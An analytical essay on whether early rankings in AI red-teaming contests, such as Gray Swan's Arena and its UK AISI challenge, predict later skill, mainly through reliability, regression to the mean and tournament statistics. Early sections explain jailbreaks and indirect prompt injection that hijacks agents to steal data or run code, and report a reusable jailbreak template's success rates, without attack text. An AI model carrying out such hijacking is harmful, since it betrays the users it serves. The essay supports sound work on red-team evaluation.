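# Does Early Contest Performance Reliably Identify Skilled AI Red Teamers?

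## What AI red-teaming contests measure and how results are used

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its failures before someone hostile does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "including unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Some red teamers work inside AI companies or for their contractors. Others take part in online contests, which pay people who can make a model break its rules. The organisers rank the contestants and use the rankings to decide whom to interview and whom to invite into professional testing. This assumes that someone who scores well early will keep finding failures later, in systems the contest never included.

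### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The targets are large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and increasingly AI agents, which are the same models connected to tools for sending email, browsing the web or running code. A developer steers such a system with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The developer's instructions, the user's message and any document the agent opens all reach the model as text through one channel, so an attacker can pass one off as another. NIST likens this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker hide database commands in ordinary data.

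In a jailbreak, the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on what the model may produce. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions of someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or web page. The victim may then be the user, who asked for something harmless and never saw the hidden text. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" and lists harms that include theft of the user's data and malicious code that the agent downloads and runs.

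Contests use people rather than an automated replay of known attacks because, according to CAISI, models grow robust to fixed lists while real attackers keep adapting to their targets. In a contest whose data CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Sponsors mainly get a measurement of models and a stock of new attacks. The ranking of people is a by-product, and rules that are good at exposing weak models are not necessarily good for comparing the people who attack them.

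### One contest from the contestant's side

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public contests since September 2024. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) announced the first, which offered $40,000 in bounties. The aim was to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts on 25 models, then launched a permanent platform, the Arena. By December 2026, the company had run 19 challenges on 147 models and paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

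The challenge that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025 shows how the format works. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules. Each contestant registered once and chatted with agents whose underlying models had code names, many of them star names such as Polaris and Vega. Contestants could be disqualified for trying to work out which company's model was behind a code name. Each agent had a list of behaviours, meaning forbidden actions or outputs, each with its own success criteria. For example, a homework helper should not complete a student's whole assignment. Other behaviours involved secrets in a database or unauthorised transactions.

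The contest released new behaviours in four weekly waves, on Saturdays, so that latecomers could still win something. After each submission, a panel of AI judges immediately told the contestant whether the attack counted as a break, meaning that the model had actually done the forbidden thing. Contestants who disagreed could appeal to human judges from UK AISI, and those whose attacks failed could change them and try again. The rules set no limit on attempts, and the rules of another contest, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, explicitly allow unlimited attempts. The 2025 rules did forbid automation, so contestants had to write every attack by hand, and they could not share successful attacks until 30 days after the contest ended.

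Only the first break of a given behaviour on a given model added to a contestant's total, and speed settled ties. The prize fund of $171,800 had five parts:

| Prize | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of waves 1 and 2, the top 60 in wave 3 and the top 100 overall |
| Share per break | $45,000 | Contestants in proportion to their breaks, above a minimum payout |
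| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on a given model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users to score a break |

So the contest awarded about three quarters of the money based on the number of breaks, and none for using fewer attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and scored over 62,000 breaks. That is roughly 900 attempts per participant and 29 per break.

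Other organisers have used different scoring rules, and the same contestants could rank differently under each. In the contest behind *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), where teams tried to extract secrets from defended models, the best attack was the one that extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by the share of submissions that succeed, then by speed. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in its prompt-injection contest.

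### What hangs on the ranking

The top ten contestants in the 2025 challenge won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people won cash, and that five contestants tied for first place and were ranked by speed alone.

Recruitment was part of the plan from the start. The announcement of the 2024 contest offered winners priority consideration for jobs and internships. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns from among the Arena's participants (Gray Swan, 2025). It was also starting a weekly series, Proving Ground, which it advertised as a way to build a record that AI companies would notice.

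Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI. The headline in Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the contest as a way "to Find the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that top performers can be invited to join the company's own red-teaming community, which works on real testing engagements. The article also describes private arenas that Gray Swan runs for AI developers, sometimes with models that have no guardrails, and only for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. A high rank can therefore lead to paid work. Choosing the right people for that work matters because a developer that hires a weak tester may mistake a lack of findings for safety.

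Contest results can reveal skill that a CV doesn't show. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at persuading models to bypass their guardrails. A recruiter who sorted CVs by security experience would probably have overlooked the lawyer. Gray Swan also counts writers and students with no formal background among its best red teamers.

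The lawyer's story is weak evidence that early scores predict later performance, though. People tell it because the lawyer came top, and it leaves out how others with high early scores did afterwards. The work has also changed since 2024, when the targets were mostly chatbots. Fredrikson says that attacking agents now takes significantly more technical expertise, because the red teamer has to configure test environments and plant material where an agent will find it, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience. A selector would want to know whether a talent for persuading chatbots carries over to the newer work.

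### Four ways to a high score

The question is whether a red teamer's rank in an early round predicts that person's later success on different behaviours, models and tools. An early round may be the first wave of one contest or the first contest a person enters. Success on different targets matters because an employer has no use for someone who can only repeat old successful attacks on old models.

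A high early score can come from the lasting skill recruiters hope to find, which is the ability to work out why an attack on an unfamiliar target failed and what to try next.

A high score can also come from effort, especially in a contest with unlimited attempts. Suppose one contestant breaks a behaviour on 10% of attempts and makes 20 attempts, while another succeeds on 2% and makes 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for the more skilled contestant and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, for the more persistent one. They would be hard to distinguish on the leaderboard, though their attack success rates (breaks divided by attempts) differ fivefold. Some contests explicitly reward persistence. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, for example, gives recognition for taking part week after week. Persistence is useful to an employer too, but the hours someone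 can give to a contest depend on their job and family, and a paid engagement may fix the hours for everyone.

A third route is to reuse one attack across many targets. The research paper on the 2025 challenge found that most successful attacks were specific to one behaviour and model, but that some worked widely with very little change. One template, with only the harmful request swapped, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours tested against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A contestant with such a template can collect breaks quickly without understanding each target. The template may stop working on later models, because the developers who co-sponsored the contest received all the attacks and can test their next models against them.

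The rest is luck. A model may refuse a request once and comply with the same words a minute later, and an automated judge may accept a doubtful break. A wave may suit what a contestant already knows. Where speed counts, the start time also matters, since each wave opened at 1 p.m. on Saturday on the US east coast, which is before dawn on Sunday in Melbourne.

### Reliability and validity

Two different properties of a score are at stake here. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If each observed score X is the sum of a lasting part T and a random error E that is unrelated to it, then

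reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Nobody can observe T directly, so researchers estimate reliability by correlating two comparable sets of scores from the same people, such as their break counts in two waves of similar difficulty. A correlation of 0.6 would suggest that 60% of the variation in scores lasts from one wave to the next and 40% is noise.

Validity is how well a score predicts the performance the selector cares about, which here is finding failures in new systems. Reliability limits validity because, under the same assumptions, the correlation between a contest score and any later measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.6 therefore allows a correlation of at most about 0.77. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, ranking contestants by typing speed would be highly reliable but would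 predict almost nothing about their ability to find failures.

If the same contestants lead both waves of a contest, luck cannot be the whole explanation, but skill, spare time and a good template all remain possible. Someone with free evenings during the first wave may still have them during the second, and a template that works on the first wave's behaviours may also work on the second's. To separate these explanations, an organiser would have to follow the same people to new targets and either equalise or record the hours they spend.

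The contest task also differs from the job. NIST's definition of red teaming includes unforeseen failures, whereas a leaderboard counts only successful attempts to elicit behaviours the organisers specified in advance. In the 2025 challenge, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average and direct attacks 5.7%, so a score that combines them may be a poor measure of a person's skill at either.

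*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions from a single line to several hundred words. The study then rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises for people, including one from Gray Swan and one from UK AISI, and gave the versions to an AI attacker, for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Because the attacker was an AI, the result applies to human red teamers only by analogy. The study also kept the attacker fixed while varying the instructions, so it can't show whether better instructions help some people more than others. That question matters most for selection, because instructions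 that help every contestant equally raise the scores without changing the ranking. Answering it would take an experiment with many attackers.

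## How luck enters an early score

### Skill plus luck

Call the lasting part of a contest score skill and the random part luck:

score = skill + luck.

In this model, a contestant's skill is the average score they would reach over many comparable rounds, and luck is how far their score in one round falls above or below that average. Psychologists developed the model, called classical test theory, in the early twentieth century to analyse mental tests. It assumes that luck averages zero and that a contestant's luck in one round is unrelated to their skill or to their luck in the next round.

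Under these assumptions, the correlation between two comparable rounds estimates the reliability, r, which is Var(skill) / Var(score). The rounds have only skill in common, so the covariance between their scores equals Var(skill), and dividing that by Var(score) gives the correlation.

In this model, anything about a contestant that lasts between rounds counts as skill, including having free evenings. Luck is whatever changes between rounds, so it depends on which rounds are compared, and Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no definition of a repeat is right for every purpose. If an organiser splits one wave's behaviours into two halves and correlates people's breaks on each, r will be high because both halves share the same week, target models and free time. If the organiser compares wave 1 with wave 3 instead, a busy week counts as bad luck. In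 a comparison of two contests a year apart, it also counts as luck if the first contest's models happened to suit someone. Each step would usually lower r. Someone hiring for work on unreleased models needs the estimate from the last comparison, which is the hardest to get.

### Why high scorers fall back

People chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Regression Toward the Mean*, an online statistics tutorial, explains this by the number of people at each level of ability. On a test where most people score far below 750, some people whose true level is 720 get lucky and score 750, and some whose true level is 780 get unlucky and score 750. There are more people at 720 than at 780, so more of the people who score 750 were lucky than unlucky.

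In the model, luck is part of the score, so the two correlate. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, gives this correlation as √(1 − r), where r is the score's reliability. The correlation between score and skill is √r. With a reliability of 0.4, the score correlates 0.77 with luck and 0.63 with skill. Whenever reliability is below one half, leaderboard scores correlate more strongly with luck than with skill.

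To predict a second score from a first, multiply the first score's distance from the mean by the slope of the regression line, which is the covariance of the two rounds divided by the variance of the first. That ratio is r again:

expected next score = mean + r × (score − mean).

Luck averages zero next time, so this is also the best straight-line estimate of the contestant's skill. Rearranged, it is the formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley made standard:

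estimated skill = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean.

Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, describes the two limiting cases. Each person's estimate equals their own score when r is 1 and the group mean when r is 0.

Suppose that scores on a leaderboard follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and that an organiser invites the top 2%. The cutoff is 2.05, and the people above it average 2.42. If r is 0.4, their expected score in the next comparable round is 0.4 × 2.42, or about 1.0, so about 1.4 of their first average was luck. About 12% of them will make the top 2% again. In a field of 1,000, 20 people make the first cut and two or three of them make the second. The table repeats the calculation for other hypothetical reliabilities.

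| Reliability | Expected next score of the top 2% | Share in the top 2% again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 42% |

Even in a very good contest, with a reliability of 0.8, more than half of the top group would fall out of it in the next wave. New names at the top of each wave therefore don't show that the results are pure luck. If they were, only 2% of the early leaders would finish at the top again. At a reliability of 0.4, early leaders are six times as likely as a random entrant to finish there.

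The regressed score also understates how unusual these people are. Schmukle points out that skill varies less than scores do, because luck adds spread, and that the standard deviation of skill is only √r times that of scores. In his example, a test has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, so someone who scores 70 has an estimated true score of 60. That looks like one standard deviation above average, but true scores have a standard deviation of only 7.07, so the person is 1.4 of those standard deviations above average. In the contest illustration, the top group's expected 0.97 is about 1.5 standard deviations of skill. A red teamer at that level would be better than roughly 94% of the field, though not as good as the early score suggested.

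Contestants who score high early can score lower later without getting worse. Kelly and Price (2005) recount how the statistician Secrist noticed that businesses with exceptional profits in one year tended to earn less the next, while very unprofitable ones tended to improve. In his 1933 book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, Secrist concluded that all companies were converging on mediocrity. The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out the mistake that same year, but prominent economists have made it again since.

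One way to avoid the mistake is to make the comparison in reverse. *Regressive research*, a paper on studies of unconscious mental processes, notes that short fathers tend to have taller sons and short sons tend to have taller fathers. Similarly, the leaders of a second wave will on average have scored lower in the first. An organiser who looked only at these leaders would think they had improved, while one who looked only at the first wave's leaders would suspect they had become complacent. A real change, such as tougher models, shifts the whole field's average, whereas regression leaves both the average and the overall spread unchanged.

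### The choice of group, and the straight line

Kelley's formula pulls each score towards the mean of a group, but a contestant belongs to several groups and, as Brennan observes, has a regressed score for each. Suppose a contestant makes 80 breaks and the reliability, r, is 0.4. If all entrants average 30 breaks, the estimate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. If the contestant is a returning entrant and returning entrants average 60, using their average instead gives 68.

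Adjusting the score of an outsider, such as the Melbourne lawyer who led the original Arena, towards the average for people with no security background would lower the estimate and bring back part of the prejudice about CVs that an open contest avoids. The lower estimate might still be more accurate, if the group averages differ and someone has measured them. An organiser has to decide whether a small gain in accuracy justifies treating two people with identical results differently.

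The formula also assumes that expected skill rises linearly with the score. Chance can break that pattern when early success leads to more success. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US music charts between 1980 and 2008. For acts with a top-20 hit, the next single's expected peak was between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next rank. Liu and Tsay's explanation is that word of mouth multiplies a lucky start, so the biggest hits owe more to luck than moderate ones.

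In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a model where performance is just skill plus noise.

A red-teaming contest might behave like the music charts if one lucky discovery, reused across many targets, produces dozens of breaks. The evidence for this comes from music and theory, not from red teaming. The possibility is a reason to check the top of a leaderboard separately, and not to assume that the person in first place is a better prospect than the person in thirtieth.

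### What more rounds can do

Luck partly cancels over several rounds, and skill doesn't. When an organiser adds up k comparable rounds, the skill part of the total is k times as large, so its variance grows by a factor of k². The luck in different rounds is independent, so its variance grows only by a factor of k. Putting these into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

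reliability of k rounds = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one wave has a reliability of 0.2 (an invented figure), the combined score from two waves has a reliability of 0.33, and from four waves 0.5. Each added wave raises reliability by less than the one before, and reaching 0.8 would take 16 waves. An organiser who picks the top 2% after one wave gets people whose skill averages 1.1 standard deviations above the field's mean. Waiting for all four waves raises that average to 1.7.

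For people in the same group with equally long records, Kelley's formula changes their estimated skill but not their order. When records differ in length, it can change the order too. Suppose one contestant enters a single wave and scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while another enters four and averages 1.5. With the same reliabilities as before, the newcomer's estimated skill is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, and the regular's is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The regular is the better choice, though a list sorted by average score would put the newcomer first.

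The Spearman-Brown formula works only if the rounds are comparable and the luck in each is independent. Four weekly waves in one month, the format of the 2025 challenge, may not meet the second condition. A new baby can hurt a contestant's results in all four waves, and an attack that happens to suit that season's models can help in all four. This kind of luck doesn't average out within the month, and it looks like skill to an analyst comparing the waves. Both the measured r and the four-wave figure therefore overstate how well the scores predict next year's performance. Four waves spread over a year, on different models, would be better evidence of a person's skill than four in a month.

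### Breaks as repeated trials

The model so far assumes a fixed amount of luck. That amount can be roughly estimated by treating each attempt as a toss of a weighted coin, where the chance of a break is the attacker's true success rate. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 challenge, so this example uses two imaginary attackers with true rates of 2% and 3%. The second succeeds 50% more often than the first, which is a large difference between professionals.

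If each attacker makes 500 attempts, the weaker one averages 10 breaks and the stronger one 15, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 3.8. The gap between their counts averages 5 breaks, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The weaker attacker therefore scores higher about 13% of the time and ties about 5% of the time. If something unrelated to skill settles the ties, the weaker attacker ranks higher in roughly one contest in six.

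The chance of a wrong order falls to 9% with 900 attempts each, about the average in the 2025 challenge, and to 0.06% with 5,000. Reducing it to 2.5% takes about 1,900 attempts each. More attempts always help, but slowly, because the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the effect of luck grows in proportion to the square root of that number.

Forecasting contests give similar figures. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster whose probabilities are all off by 10 percentage points with an imaginary rival who knows the true probabilities. The less accurate forecaster still wins 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400.

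MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, also applied this to his own victory in a departmental contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He had won by 0.002 on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts. By his rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is more than about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. Rank alone leaves out the size of the lead, which was zero among the five contestants who tied for first in the 2025 challenge.

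Unlike coin tosses, attempts on a real leaderboard get harder once a contestant has broken the easy targets, because only the first break of each behaviour on each model counts. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is a bigger problem.

### Attempts that share an idea

A red teamer who makes 500 attempts has fewer than 500 ideas, because many of the attempts reword the same idea. For example, a red teamer might present a forbidden request as dialogue in a play and try it in 25 wordings. If the target model detects the forbidden request despite this framing, most of the 25 will fail; otherwise, several may succeed. Because their results are correlated, these attempts reveal much less about the red teamer than 25 unrelated attempts would.

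Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Their correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of attempts per idea and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts that share an idea. Dividing the actual number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number. If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 1, all the attempts at one idea count as a single trial.

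Suppose each of the two imaginary attackers makes 500 attempts, 25 on each of 20 ideas, and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 500 attempts give about as much information as 61 independent ones. The attacker with the 2% success rate now beats the one with 3% about one time in three, up from one in six in the earlier calculation.

Making more attempts with the same ideas adds little information. If both go on to 5,000 attempts with the same 20 ideas, the design effect rises to 75.7 and the effective number only to 66, so ten times as many attempts add the equivalent of five. However long they continue, the effective number can't exceed the number of ideas divided by ρ, which here is 67. If they instead spread the 5,000 attempts over 200 ideas, the effective number is about 610. The amount of information a contest provides about its entrants therefore depends mainly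 on how many distinct ideas they test, which leaderboards don't show.

The value of ρ in these examples is a guess, but researchers have measured the same effect in tests of AI models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for models' scores on tests whose questions come in related groups. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, and on a third test it grew by only 10%. An attack reworded for ten behaviours resembles a problem translated into ten languages, but the correlation among human attackers' attempts could be higher or lower than in any of these tests.

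Miller also splits the luck in a test score into two parts, one from which questions the test happened to include and the other from randomness in the model's answers. Asking the same question several times reduces only the second part. Similarly, resubmitting one prompt in a contest until it works averages out the randomness in the model's responses. It doesn't reduce the larger element of luck, which is whether the contestant's few ideas happened to suit that wave, because only new ideas and new targets can average that out.

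Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes a stricter position. When an expert sends a hundred probes and shapes each one based on the last, Kaur counts a single trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial means starting again with nothing carried over. Kaur is asking how much a failed attack reveals about a model's safety, so the argument needs some adjustment for judging people. Learning from the last probe is part of the skill an employer wants, so a long adaptive campaign is a good thing to observe, but it is still one observation. On this view, a contestant who spends a month on one set of targets has produced closer to one data point than to 900, and each wave of new behaviours adds at most one more.

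The usual formulas for margins of error also need many independent groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50, below which the standard correction for grouping tends to understate the uncertainty. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the grouping gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. A contestant with 20 ideas has only 20 groups, so even a properly corrected margin of error may be too narrow.

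### Picking the best of many entrants

Comparing two attackers also understates the problem for a recruiter, who looks at the top of a long list. If 1,000 equally skilled contestants each make 500 independent attempts with a 2% success rate, the expected score is 10 breaks. The winner will typically have 21 or 22, which looks like a success rate above 4%. That record would be very hard to attribute to chance if viewed alone, because an entrant named in advance has only about a 0.14% probability of scoring 21 or more. Among 1,000 entrants, however, at least one will probably do so.

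Real contestants differ in skill, so the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. If scores are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.4, the winner among 10 entrants scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.62 is skill and 0.92 is luck. Among 1,000 entrants, the winner averages 3.24, of which 1.30 is skill and 1.94 is luck. The larger field produces a more skilled winner, but that winner's score will also fall further, on average, in a later contest, because luck makes up 60% of the margin above the mean in both fields and the margin is larger.

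A large field also favours erratic performers. Liu and Tsay describe a model by the organisation theorist James March in which the top performer among many competitors is likely to be the most variable one, whatever its average. As an invented example, suppose 500 steady contestants average 12 breaks with a standard deviation of 2, and 500 erratic ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. The best steady contestant will finish with about 18 breaks and the best erratic one with about 25, so first place will nearly always go to the group with the lower average. A contestant who spends the whole wave on one long shot is erratic in this sense, and a contest that pays only for high finishes encourages this. Whether it is a fault depends on the job. A developer that hires ten red teamers to find one catastrophic failure may want some who gamble, but a developer that needs every feature of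 a product checked does not.

Selecting skilled people also makes it harder to tell them apart in the next round. March found that the chances of promotion or dismissal hardly varied from one Wisconsin school superintendent to another. Liu and Tsay connect this with the paradox of skill. People who have passed the same filters are all able and differ little in skill, so luck accounts for more of the difference in their later results. In the normal example, the variance of skill among the top 2% in a round with a reliability of 0.4 is about a third smaller than in the whole field, while the variance due to luck in the next round is unchanged. A contest among those people alone would have a reliability of about 0.3. An organiser who invites the leaders of an open contest into a private one and ranks them again should therefore trust the second ranking less than the first, unless the private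 contest lasts longer or tests more distinct ideas.

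## Who wins a large tournament in simulation

In the examples so far, the people at the top of a leaderboard are partly lucky but still more skilled than most of the field. In one simulation of forecasting tournaments, however, the most skilled contestants never come first. Whether the same can happen in red-teaming contests depends on what causes this result.

### Aldous's tournament

In a prediction tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of the same future events and are scored against what happens. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated one with 100 yes-or-no questions. Nobody can observe the true probability of a real event, but Aldous could set it in the simulation. Ten questions had a true probability of 5%, ten had 15%, and so on up to 95%. A forecaster who states a probability q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't.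 The forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins.

Aldous measures accuracy by σ, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the true ones. Over n questions,

expected penalty = Σ p(1 − p) + nσ².

The first term comes from the randomness of the events and is the same for everyone. In this tournament it is 16.75, the score a forecaster who knew every true probability would average. Only the second term depends on skill. A typical error of 10 percentage points adds 100 × 0.1², or 1 point.

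On each question, a simulated forecaster with an error of 10 percentage points stated a probability either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, at random. When two forecasters competed, the more accurate one usually won. A forecaster with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 in 78% of tournaments, and one with an error of 20 beat one with an error of 25 in 76%. When their errors differed by 10 points, the more accurate forecaster won around 90% of the time.

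Aldous then simulated a tournament with 300 forecasters whose errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

### Why the best forecasters lose

The most accurate forecasters give nearly the same answers, so the best of them scores little better than the rest. Forecasters who are off by about 10 percentage points differ more from one another, because each is too high on some questions and too low on others. By chance, a few of them are too high mostly on events that happen and too low mostly on events that don't. With so many of them in the tournament, at least one will probably outscore all of the most accurate forecasters.

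Small errors also add little to a forecaster's penalty, because the penalty depends on the square of the error. In MacKay's comparison, a forecaster who is 10 percentage points off can beat a perfect one over 100 questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. The perfect forecaster says 50% each time and always gets a total penalty of 25. The other says 40% or 60% and averages 26, with a standard deviation of 1. The weaker forecaster wins when its penalty is more than one standard deviation below its average, which happens about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the average gap between them grows to 4 points and the standard deviation only to 2, so the chance falls to 2%.

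A forecaster's average loss grows with the square of their error, but the effect of luck grows only in proportion to the error. A moderate error therefore increases the effect of luck a lot but the average loss only a little. The table applies this roughly to Aldous's tournament. In the last column, each forecaster has luck of 2.5 standard deviations, about what the luckiest of 100 people would have.

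| True rank among 300 | Typical error (percentage points) | Average loss to a perfect forecaster | Standard deviation due to luck | Result with very good luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 0 | Level |
| 50th | 5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Ahead by 0.8 |
| 100th | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | Ahead by 1.0 |
| 150th | 15 | 2.25 | 1.2 | Ahead by 0.8 |
| 200th | 20 | 4 | 1.6 | Ahead by 0.1 |
| 300th | 30 | 9 | 2.5 | Behind by 2.9 |

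The paradox weakens, and winning becomes better evidence of skill, when the whole field is less accurate, including the best forecasters. As Aldous raised the range of errors in steps from 0–30 percentage points to 15–45, lower-ranked forecasters soon became less likely to win than higher-ranked ones, as in sport, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. In a weaker field, the same increase in error adds more to the average penalty. Going from 0 to 10 percentage points adds 1 point, while going from 15 to 25 adds 4. The best forecasters in such a field also disagree with one another, so some of them get lucky too.

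More questions help, but the number needed depends heavily on how close to the best entrant the organiser wants the winner to be. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that, under any rule for choosing the winner, the minimum number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants and with the inverse square of the acceptable gap in accuracy. Going from 100 entrants to 10,000 doubles the minimum, and halving the gap quadruples it.

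### Errors that people share

Aldous warns that the model is unrealistic in two ways. Its forecasters have no general tendency to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent across both questions and contestants. Aldous considers the second problem more serious. Real forecasters rely on much the same evidence, so most of them are likely to be wrong in the same direction on any given question. Their sets of guesses are therefore less varied, and one is less likely to match the outcomes by luck.

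In a variation on the model where every forecaster guesses too high, the most accurate one has a comparatively large chance of winning. If half guess too high and half too low, one of the more accurate forecasters tends to win when events happen about as often as their true probabilities imply, and a biased one can win when they don't. The paradox was even stronger when Aldous drew the errors from a continuous range instead of making them all the same size.

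The simulation therefore shows that a tournament can favour moderately good forecasters over the best, but not that real tournaments do. Aldous acknowledges that real top forecasters have kept much of their accuracy from one year to the next. A later paper on the same model, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), notes that the spread of scores in a tournament can be used to estimate roughly how accurate its top scorers are, but only under assumptions that are hard to check.

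### Prizes that reward risk

Aldous's simulated forecasters report what they believe, but real forecasters have a reason not to if only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, similarly modelled both the games and what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

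Even a perfect forecaster can improve its chance of a top finish by misstating its confidence. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect predictor competing against 30 other forecasters over five questions. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% when it misstated its confidence on two questions. In another simulation, with ten questions and 35 entrants, the most successful strategy was to pick the question with the forecast closest to 50% and randomly change that forecast to 0% or 100%, and unskilled forecasters reached the top five more often than skilled, honest ones.

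A clear leader has the opposite incentive, to avoid risk. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers one expert among rivals who know nothing and report 50% for every event. If the expert knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a certain way, reporting 70% gives a better chance of winning than reporting 90%. An expert who reports 90% beats the rivals only if more than 70% of the events go the expected way, while one who reports 70% needs just over 60%. Unlike most effects of luck, this incentive doesn't disappear as the number of questions grows. MacKay did the same in the World Cup contest, submitting more cautious probabilities for the last few matches to protect a lead.

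Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a single winner must include some randomness to always make honesty the strictly better choice. Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. Paying everyone according to their score also works, but is less exciting to advertise.

The same problem arises wherever people can choose how much risk to take. In a model of promotions, Fang and Noe's *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (2022) shows that candidates take bigger risks when many compete for a few places, which weakens the link between performance and ability. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) finds that limiting the number of contestants can improve selection. The earlier calculation, in which a larger field produced a more skilled winner, treated luck as fixed. If contestants respond to a larger field by taking bigger risks, some or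 all of that advantage disappears.

### Why counting breaks is different

Aldous contrasts forecasting with contests where points directly reflect skill, such as shooting baskets. A missed shot normally scores nothing, but a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gains from the error almost half the time.

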